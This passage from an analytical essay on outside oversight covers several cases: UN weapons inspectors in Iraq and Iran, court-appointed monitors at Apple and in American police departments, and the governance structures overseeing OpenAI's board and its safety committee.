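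Iraq still denied that it had been designing a weapon. In September another team, acting on an intelligence tip, found the weapon programme's records in two buildings in central Baghdad. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors take the records away. The team stayed in the car park for four days, while television broadcast the standoff around the world, until the Council threatened to enforce its demands and Iraq gave way. The records included a progress report on the design of a bomb.

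Both times the inspectors had specific evidence, and a united Council was ready to act on it. Iraq mostly conceded what it could no longer deny. Even after July, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it kept lying about the purpose of Al Atheer, its main weapon-development site. But Thorne also recalls that once Iraq's leaders decided to end a particular deception, the Iraqis cooperated fully in ending it. For example, the inspectors cut up the magnets with a tool that the Iraqis had developed.

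UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq denied making biological weapons until July 1995, when it admitted doing so after UNSCOM had traced its huge imports of material for growing bacteria. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of records. According to an IAEA summary reprinted by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, no key nuclear issue was outstanding by December 1998.

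By then Iraq had less to gain from cooperating. The Council had promised to lift the oil embargo once Iraq disarmed, but in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that disarmament alone should end the sanctions.

### American spying through UNSCOM

UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which usually kept paying them. It also borrowed an American U-2 spy plane, and from 1996 its teams used listening devices to learn how Iraq moved files and equipment ahead of inspections. UNSCOM's leaders approved the eavesdropping, which served the commission's own work.

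The United States also used UNSCOM for its own purposes. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence services had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and used it to listen to Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. His evidence came from American government employees and documents. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use inspections to learn about matters outside UNSCOM's remit, including Saddam's whereabouts. His successor, Richard Butler, denied allowing any spying. The American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 began hours after the inspectors left Baghdad and hit some of the units that protected Saddam, but it is less clear how far such information guided the bombing.

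Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, often as an excuse for keeping them out, and the disclosures showed that the accusation was partly true. Russia, China and France were already uneasy about UNSCOM, and it never returned to Iraq. For nearly four years, no UN inspector searched for weapons there under the Council's disarmament mandate. A backer that uses a monitor to spy damages the monitored party's trust in the monitor. Even a party willing to comply needs that trust, since Saddam could not safely let inspectors into a palace if they might tell a hostile air force where he slept.

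In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new inspectors were UN employees from many countries, and the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. Their funding came from a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, which the UN held in its own account. Iraq therefore paid for the inspections but, unlike a factory owner in Gujarat, had no say over who carried them out. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them information in return.

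Some UNSCOM veterans complained that UNMOVIC had lost experienced weapons experts in the change. Inspectors also still needed intelligence from governments, which had supplied both the photographs of the magnets and the tip about the Baghdad buildings. Blix's rule let UNMOVIC keep receiving tips, but UNMOVIC gave governments nothing in return, and they could decide how much to share.

### Blix and ElBaradei in 2003

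Iraq readmitted inspectors on 27 November 2002, after the Council had given it a last chance to comply and the United States had begun to prepare for war. Blix had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, including when it missed the secret programme. Mohamed ElBaradei now led the agency and its nuclear inspections.

By the end of February, UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to a UN release carried by the New Zealand news site Scoop. The inspectors never gave advance notice, and Iraq nearly always let them in promptly. The IAEA had made 139 inspections at some 106 locations by 27 January, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief Un Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*.

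ElBaradei gave the firmer verdict. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, he told the Council on 7 March that his agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents the American government had cited about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

Blix was more guarded. In January he had said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On 7 March, his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003) described more cooperation. Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, whose range exceeded the limit. His teams had looked for mobile biological laboratories and underground stores and found neither. But Iraq had provided few new documents, and only 10 of the 38 people asked for private interviews had accepted the inspectors' terms.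 Blix did not declare that Iraq had disarmed, and said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

Colin Powell, Albright's successor, replied at the same meeting that Iraq had still not made a basic decision to disarm. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had repeatedly missed what Iraq was doing. The IAEA had done so before 1991, but inspectors had since uncovered much of the arsenal that earlier inspections had missed. American officials also argued that Iraq had to prove its innocence and that it cooperated only under threat. Blix agreed that the inspectors' easy access was probably due to "strong outside pressure". That pressure made the inspections work, but it also shortened the time for them, because governments could not keep an invasion force waiting in the desert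 indefinitely.

Some of the case for war did not depend on the inspections. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. In 2016 a British public inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. The Council was divided and never authorised the war. The inspectors largely met the first three requirements in the multiplication set out earlier, but the states that decided on war were free to ignore their reports.

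The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March and the war began the next day. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country, read captured files and questioned detained officials. Its first head, David Kay, had led the inspectors in the Baghdad car park in 1991. He told the Senate in January 2004 that almost everyone had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The group's main report, published that autumn under his successor, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its chemical stockpile that year and given up its biological programme by 1996. Searchers found some old chemical shells but no current stockpile. Duelfer also thought that Saddam had hoped to resume some of the work once sanctions ended.

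### How hard it is to prove absence

An inspector can prove that a weapon exists by finding it. Proving that there are none requires a judgement about how likely the search was to find them. Let p be the probability that a government gives, before the search, to Iraq's having banned weapons, and d the chance that inspectors would have found them by now if they existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that Iraq has them is

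p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance the search would have found weapons | Belief after finding nothing, starting at 50% | Belief after finding nothing, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Two governments can read the same report, agree on how thorough the inspectors were and still draw different conclusions because they started with different levels of suspicion. If a government starts out 90% sure that Iraq has banned weapons, a search that finds nothing would lower that to 5% only if the search had about a 99.4% chance of finding weapons that were there.

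The chance of detection, d, also depends on the weapon. Enriching uranium takes large buildings and a great deal of electricity, whereas a small laboratory can make anthrax. ElBaradei could therefore draw firmer conclusions than Blix from a similar effort. If a government assumes that Iraq has moved the weapons whenever inspectors find nothing at a site, it has in effect set d close to zero, and further inspections cannot change its mind.

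Iraq had also made it hard to verify that it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons, without inspectors present and without adequate records. In 2003 it dug up a disposal site to show what it had destroyed there. Blix pointed out that counting the bombs at the site would not show how many Iraq had made. If an old production figure was too high, inspectors could not distinguish weapons that had never existed from weapons that Iraq was hiding.

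Iraq's concealment then seemed to confirm the suspicion, but how strongly it counted as evidence of weapons depended on whether Iraq had other reasons to hide things. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government puts the chance that Iraq is armed at 47%, the table's figure after a thorough search, and then notices evasive behaviour. If it thinks an armed Iraq would behave this way 90% of the time and a disarmed Iraq only 30%, its estimate rises to about 73%. But if a disarmed Iraq would be evasive 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 50%.

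Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react. He also feared that inspectors would help his enemies find him. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), doubts that he was bluffing. She argues that the regime struggled to make its own officials cooperate and to decide how much of its past to admit, since each admission exposed earlier lies.

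Even Iraq's attempts to comply could look like concealment. American analysts saw evidence of a cover-up in an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi records for the American military, concluded in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that the Iraqi officers were trying to make sure nothing forbidden remained.

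South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret, but the IAEA verified that they were gone. According to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, the South African government announced in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and invited inspectors to every site involved. It wanted the world to know that the weapons no longer existed and had little else to protect, so it was open with the inspectors, which made their finding believable.

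### Access withdrawn in Iran

Since June 2025 Iran has withdrawn most of the access it used to give. On 12 June the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The agency pulled its inspectors out for safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). A September agreement on resuming inspections lasted until Iran cancelled it in November. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. The agency cannot say what has become of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security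 Council, but Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Two days later a deputy foreign minister refused access to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over. He suspected that the inspections were really meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

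## Court-appointed monitors at Apple and in American police departments

Blix and ElBaradei reported to a Security Council that could not agree on what to do next. A monitor appointed by an American court reports to one judge, who can punish a company or a city for disobeying court orders. This gives the monitor much firmer backing, but most judges act only on disputes that somebody brings to them, so the monitor may lose authority if the government lawyers who brought the case lose interest.

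### How a monitorship begins and ends

A court-ordered monitorship starts with a lawsuit. If the plaintiff wins at trial, the judge can issue an injunction, an order that tells the defendant what to do or stop doing, and appoint a monitor to check compliance. More often the two sides settle and ask the judge to turn their settlement into an order, known as a consent decree. A defendant who breaks either kind of order is in contempt of court. The defendant pays the monitor, and the judge specifies in the order which documents the monitor may demand, whom he may interview, how often he reports and when his term ends.

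Companies under criminal investigation often get a monitor through an agreement with prosecutors rather than a court order. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but put off the trial for a few years while the company pays a penalty and reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. Either may require the company to hire a monitor, and judges have little say. HSBC, a British bank, accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting failures in its controls against money laundering. A customer later asked to read the monitor's report, and the trial judge ordered the release of an edited version. An appeals court reversed that order in 2017, reasoning that prosecutors, not judges, supervise such agreements.

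| | Apple | Police consent decree | Agreement with prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the monitor | The judge, from the plaintiffs' candidates | Usually both sides propose and the judge appoints | Prosecutors, usually from the company's candidates |
| Who pays | Apple | The city | The company |
| Who reads the reports | The judge, the plaintiffs and, in edited form, the public | The judge and the public | Prosecutors and the company |
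| Who can end it early | The judge | The judge | Prosecutors |

### Apple and Michael Bromwich

In early 2010, Apple was about to launch the iPad and wanted to sell books on it. Amazon charged $9.99 for many new e-books, which publishers thought was too low. After a trial in 2013, Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had helped five of the six largest American publishers conspire to raise prices. The plaintiffs, the Justice Department and 33 states and territories, had asked for a monitor who would serve ten years and check Apple's compliance with the whole judgment, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2014) later recounted. Cote gave them much less. According to Courthouse News' *Apple E-Book Injunction Less Strict Than Sought*, the monitor would serve two years unless she extended the term, and report every six months on Apple's practices and training.

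Only the plaintiffs could freely propose candidates, though Apple could object to them. In October 2013 Cote chose Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department. He had supervised many complex investigations but had little experience of antitrust law, so she named an antitrust specialist alongside him (Fortune, 2013).

Apple and Bromwich quarrelled almost at once. *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's ruling on Apple's attempt to remove him, describes the dispute. The injunction required Bromwich to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, which Apple took to mean he should wait until January 2014. Within six days he had asked to interview board members, and by the sixteenth he was accusing the company of stalling. He then wrote to Tim Cook, the chief executive, and to the directors, urging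 them to deal with him directly instead of through their outside lawyers. He told one director that a monitor has to "crawl into a company". He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour for himself and $1,025 for the antitrust lawyer, and he billed $138,432 for his first two weeks.

Apple argued that an investigator who bills by the hour has a reason to start early, ask for more interviews and stay longer. The Justice Department approved Bromwich's fees, so Apple's opponents decided what Apple paid him. This gave him more reason to please the plaintiffs, whereas a monitor under the auditee-pays model has to please the party he examines. When Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship in December, Bromwich wrote a sworn statement about his dealings with the company, and the plaintiffs filed it in support of their brief. Apple said he had taken sides and asked Cote to disqualify him.

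Cote refused in January 2014. She regarded Bromwich's statement as a reply to Apple's criticisms and saw no bias in it, but she confirmed that Apple's staff could have a lawyer present at interviews. She had earlier proposed monthly private briefings with Bromwich but dropped the idea when Apple objected. In February an appeals panel declined to suspend the monitorship but held the plaintiffs to a narrow reading of it that they had already conceded. Under that reading, Bromwich could assess Apple's compliance programme and how the company taught it to staff, but could not investigate whether staff were obeying the law.

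In May 2015 the appeals court upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify Bromwich, though without much enthusiasm. Judge Dennis Jacobs thought it "remarkable" that an agent of the court would help one side in a dispute before that court. He called the fee arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". But any replacement would also have to be paid, so the fee was no reason to remove Bromwich in particular. Jacobs also noted that all of Bromwich's earlier monitorships had come from settlements. Those companies had welcomed him, and Bromwich seems to have expected the same from Apple, which had lost at trial and was still appealing.

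Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but put more of the blame on Apple. Cote had given the company a quick way to complain: it could tell the plaintiffs within ten days, then go to her if they could not agree. Apple hardly used this process. It raised the 90-day question with her only when the 90 days were nearly over, and it waited almost two months to raise the hourly rate, which mediation then cut to $1,000. Apple had good grounds to object to the letters and a fair point about the fee, but by saving its complaints for one large motion, it acted as if it wanted to get rid of its monitor rather than correct him.

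In his last report, in October 2015, Bromwich wrote that Apple had a "positive story to tell" but had been its "own worst enemy" in obstructing him, according to Courthouse News. MacRumors (2015) reported that the Justice Department was largely satisfied with Apple's reforms and recommended against extending his term. Cote let it expire that week. She credited the monitorship with a complete overhaul of Apple's antitrust compliance programme.

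It is unclear whether the new programme made Apple less likely to fix prices. After February 2014 Bromwich could examine the training but not the conduct it was supposed to change, so he had little chance of discovering a second conspiracy. Apple had the money to fight him for two years but could not remove him, because the judge and the plaintiffs continued to support him. The fight did, however, help to keep his remit narrow.

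### What police consent decrees require

A 1994 law allows the Justice Department to sue a police department that shows a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. By 2017 it had investigated 69 agencies and settled with 40. Half of the settlements were consent decrees and half were memoranda that no court could enforce. A typical decree requires new rules on force, stops and searches, along with better training, more complete records and a working system for investigating complaints. Teams of former police chiefs, lawyers and academics bid for the monitoring contract.

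The monitor scores the department on each paragraph of the consent decree. In Chicago, a written policy earns preliminary compliance, training officers on it earns secondary compliance, and following it on the street earns full compliance. In October 2026 Chicago had reached preliminary compliance with 99% of the obligations its monitor could assess, according to Police1's *Chicago PD reaches preliminary compliance milestone with consent decree* (2026). That figure mostly measures whether the right documents exist. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Shot and Killed as Many People in First 5 Months* reported that officers' reports of using force rose 47% between 2023 and 2024. Some of the increase may come from officers reporting their use of force more fully, which better oversight should encourage. When the department found policy violations in the reports of force, supervisors corrected the officers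 only 3% of the time.

Other requirements have numerical targets. Oakland, California, agreed to 51 reforms in 2003, including finishing at least 85% of its most serious internal investigations within 180 days. In early 2026 the figure was 83%, according to KTVU's *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years*. The police chief told the judge that he had not wanted to compromise complicated cases to meet a deadline. This was a convenient excuse, but a department could indeed meet the target by investigating badly.

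Cleveland's monitor, Christine Cole, reported in March 2026 that the city had reached substantial compliance on the use of force, crisis intervention and support for officers, but not on seven other sections, including searches and accountability. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Monitor*, she found that more than 90% of police stops were constitutional. Journalists had earlier found that officers stopped and searched Black drivers at far higher rates than white drivers. Both findings can be true, because officers may have a lawful reason for each stop even if they look for such reasons more often with some drivers.

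### Whether monitored departments kill fewer people

Goh (2020), a criminologist, tried to determine whether federal intervention reduces the number of people police kill. Official counts miss about half of these deaths, so she used Fatal Encounters, a database built from news reports, public records and volunteers' research. She followed more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016 and estimated how deaths changed in the 36 that underwent some form of intervention.

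| Federal action | Estimated change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation by the Justice Department | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Letter recommending changes, with no legal force | 85% more |

These figures are thin evidence that a decree works only if somebody checks it, though that would fit the multiplication set out earlier. The 36 departments are split into several groups, so each estimate depends on a small number of cities. A significant result for one group but not for another does not establish that the two groups differ.

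Nobody assigned the monitors at random, either. The Justice Department usually investigates after a notorious incident, when deaths may be unusually high. Suppose a city's police kill ten people in an average year, and investigators arrive after a year with fourteen deaths. A return to ten would look like a 29% fall even if the investigators did nothing. Goh's data cover many years for each department, which only partly solves this problem. Judges and officials also choose with some care which decrees need a monitor, so the monitored cities probably differed from the others beforehand.

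The result for letters is another reason for caution. Goh suggests that departments may have seen the letters as a mild penalty and carried on as before, but that explains no change better than it explains an 85% rise. The George W. Bush administration relied on letters between 2000 and 2008 and started no new settlements, so comparing letters with decrees partly means comparing two periods.

In *Policing the Police* (2020), the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer compared crime in cities whose police departments were under federal investigation with crime elsewhere. Most investigations led to small falls in crime. In five cities, however, the investigation followed a death that had caused national outrage, and there they estimated almost 900 additional homicides and about 34,000 additional felonies over two years. The likely reason is that officers stopped doing much of their work. In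 Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced.

That study also has a selection problem, because the outrage that led to the investigations could itself have changed how officers and residents behaved. It also examines investigations rather than monitoring, and Chicago's monitor did not start until 2019, more than three years after the investigation began. Devi and Fryer considered whether stricter consent decrees could explain the extra crime and concluded that the data did not fit that explanation. In a paper on the federal investigation of Seattle's police, Campbell notes that it is still unclear whether oversight can reduce police activity without increasing crime.

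### Paid to find more work

The Appeal, a news site on criminal justice, published an essay by someone who had worked on New Orleans's consent decree, which had cost about $55 million by then. The writer calls monitoring big business and complains that monitors help design the measures by which they later declare success. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, argues in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) that decrees are the most burdensome and expensive way to reform a department. The paper compares average crime in the three years before and after a decree and reports increases in many cities. It doesn't compare these cities with similar ones that had no decree, so it cannot separate the effect of the decrees from other changes in those years.

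The conservative Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* found that the decree had no appreciable effect on police conduct or on public opinion of the department. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, and the pandemic and the protests of 2020 complicated the early years of the decree, which began in 2019.

The financial objection is harder to answer. Auditors in Gujarat earned more by overlooking pollution, whereas a monitor who bills by the hour earns more by finding another problem and may report faults that hardly matter. Reporting more faults raises the chance of catching a real violation, but the false alarms reduce what the defendant gains by complying. A company or city that complains about the bills also risks annoying the monitor, who reports to the judge.

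A monitor has reasons to finish as well. Reforming one city is the best way to win work from the next, which may be why The Appeal's concern is easy success rather than endless work. The judge also has the final say on when the job is over. In Oakland, the monitor, Robert Warshaw, reported the missed target just as Judge William Orrick was preparing to end the oversight, and the lawyers who had brought the case asked for another year. Orrick ended it anyway on 29 September 2026. By then the oversight had lasted 23 years, and he could have asked much earlier whether every one of the 51 reforms was worth the wait.

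Courts and governments can also write better contracts. In 2021 Merrick Garland, then attorney general, required new decrees with police departments to cap monitors' fees and schedule a hearing after five years on whether to end the decree. Baltimore's judge ends the decree one section at a time, once the department has complied with that section for a year, according to CBS News' *Baltimore police found compliant in several more sections of federal consent decree*. The monitor's work therefore shrinks as the department improves. A fixed fee would stop rewarding monitors for delay, but it would give them a reason to skimp, as Gujarat's underpaid auditors did.

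### When the backer loses interest

The Justice Department's support for monitors has shifted with each recent change of president. Jeff Sessions restricted police consent decrees on his last day as attorney general in 2018, and Garland lifted the restriction in 2021. In May 2025, under Donald Trump's second administration, the department turned against police decrees again and also narrowed its use of corporate monitors. Under its new policy, criminal prosecutors were to impose a monitor only if the benefits outweighed the costs, and to cap the monitor's hourly rates. These limits addressed a legitimate complaint about fees. But the department also reviewed existing monitorships and ended some of them early, which prosecutors can do without a judge's approval.

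Boeing lost its prospective monitor in the same month. Two crashes of its 737 Max airliner had killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 the company entered a deferred prosecution agreement, with no outside monitor, to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators about the aircraft. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. Prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years.

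Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea that December. He objected to a clause about diversity in the choice of the monitor, and to terms that gave the court almost no part in choosing or supervising the monitor. The department then negotiated a non-prosecution agreement, under which Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead. The consultant would still report to the government, but no court would supervise the work or enforce the findings. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the new agreement did not secure the accountability that air passengers needed, but he did not think the law allowed him to refuse.

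A police consent decree is harder to abandon once a judge has signed it, because it has no force until then, according to Sahan Journal. Louisville and Minneapolis agreed to decrees in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, but no judge had signed them by May 2025, when the U.S. Department of Justice moved to drop both cases. The department argued that its previous leadership had mistaken statistical disparities for deliberate discrimination. It also closed investigations of several other police forces.

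Judge Benjamin Beaton dismissed the Louisville case for good on the last day of 2025. According to Louisville Public Media's *Judge tosses out federal police reform plan for Louisville* (2026), he complained that Biden's officials had refused to share the data behind their accusations, which left him no basis for ordering such large changes. By then the city had hired a consulting firm to provide monitors, who report to a commission of residents and campaigners. The mayor chose this arrangement, and a later mayor could end it. Minneapolis has more protection because a state court enforces its separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department.

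It is too early to measure what the federal withdrawal did to policing. According to ProPublica, the American Civil Liberties Union reviewed use-of-force reports from four communities that the department had dropped, including both cities, and found that officers were still misusing Tasers. But most of the reports date from before the withdrawal.

Cleveland has had a signed decree since 2015. In February 2026 the city and the Justice Department, the two sides in the lawsuit, jointly asked Judge Solomon Oliver to end it. The city's police commission, a body of citizens, opposed the request. Cole's reports gave Oliver an independent account of what remained undone. He refused in May because the city still had "a ways to go", according to WYSO's *Judge rejects Cleveland's request to end federal police consent decree* (2026). The Justice Department appealed two months later. Oliver has since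 kept the oversight in place until at least October 2028, as News 5 Cleveland's *Judge rules federal oversight of Cleveland must continue for two more years* reports.

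## Oversight written into company charters: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

Christine Cole could keep reporting on Cleveland's police because a judge backed her and the city could not dismiss her. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, accepted oversight without a lawsuit. Each wrote into its founding documents that people with no financial stake in its success would have power over its board. They are external monitors only in a loose sense, since a director is legally part of the company. But most of them work elsewhere, and part of their role is to examine what the executives do. They can also act on their findings themselves, whereas most monitors have to persuade a judge or a regulator.

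### A board without shares

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do), benefits all of humanity. They soon realised they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft later invested $13 billion. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive, and the directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors.

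In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The outsiders held no equity in OpenAI, and Altman had no direct stake either.

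Much of the evidence about how this board worked comes from a trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). McCauley testified that the structure could resist pressure from investors but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had come to doubt what Altman told the board. Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*).

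Microsoft had better access to information about OpenAI than the company's outside directors did. By 2023 its contracts allowed it to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, while the directors relied largely on the chief executive, whom they might one day have to dismiss. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors' authority over him was mostly formal.

### Five days in November 2023

At the request of other directors, Sutskever wrote a report on Altman's leadership. In it, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. The board's public statement, issued by OpenAI (2023), gave as its only reason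 that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and included no examples.

The directors had not warned Microsoft before dismissing Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get a clear explanation from them afterwards. He called their handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". Microsoft announced that it would hire both men and then offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. By Monday hundreds of employees were threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that day that Sutskever had joined them and said he deeply regretted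 his part.

The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive Altman's departure. Microsoft's offer then removed most of the risk of leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working under the board is worth 50 to an employee if her colleagues stay and 10 if they go. If the best job she could find on her own is worth 30, she will leave only if she expects the others to leave. A guaranteed job at Microsoft worth 70 is better than staying, whatever the others do. If Altman's return is worth 100 to her, she has good reason to threaten to leave unless he is reinstated, and the board has good reason to believe her because she would rather work at Microsoft than stay without him.

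On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever voted for his return and later testified that he had feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI. He, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026).

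Hurwicz's distinction between an institution's rules and the "true game" fits these five days well, except that nobody had to make an illegal move. Employees were free to resign, and a rival was free to hire them. The charter let the directors decide who ran OpenAI, but it could not give them control over the people and computers that made the company valuable.

The directors could have stayed in place while OpenAI's employees left. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But the research would probably have continued at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. Microsoft had a licence to the technology, supplied the computers and was ready to employ the researchers. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

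### Whether the board was right

The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It found that the old directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. They had moved quickly, without warning any of the main stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

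That last finding seems to conflict with Sutskever's report, which did mention safety. Both can be true, because directors who can't believe their chief executive can't oversee safety either, even if they aren't worried about a particular product. McCauley testified that their doubts mattered more because the stakes were about to rise. Altman answered that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

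WilmerHale's clients owed their seats to Altman's return, and they published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. Its criticism of the process still seems fair. The directors made a serious accusation but kept the evidence to themselves, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a board that was mostly unfamiliar to them. In the directors' defence, a full inquiry would have given Altman time to organise resistance, which he managed to do anyway. Their main problem was that they had no established way to act short of dismissing him, whereas bank supervisors can write a letter, lower a grade and draft an order long before they remove a manager.

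### The foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised to raise money more easily. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received a slightly larger stake, and its returns were no longer capped.

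The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object, and they obtained commitments in exchange. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that vote on directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the change.

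The agreement also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee a smaller power that the 2023 directors lacked. The committee may require OpenAI to make a model safer and may halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives what its directors receive, but he cannot be a director himself. The other three members are also OpenAI directors, among them Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Altman left the committee in 2024.

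Kolter said in 2025 that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had, and declined to say whether it had ever used them. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour. The testimony suggests that a board can use a limited power regularly without provoking a revolt, because people don't threaten to resign over a postponed launch. However, the committee would also have met no resistance if it had asked only for what the executives were willing to grant. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted.

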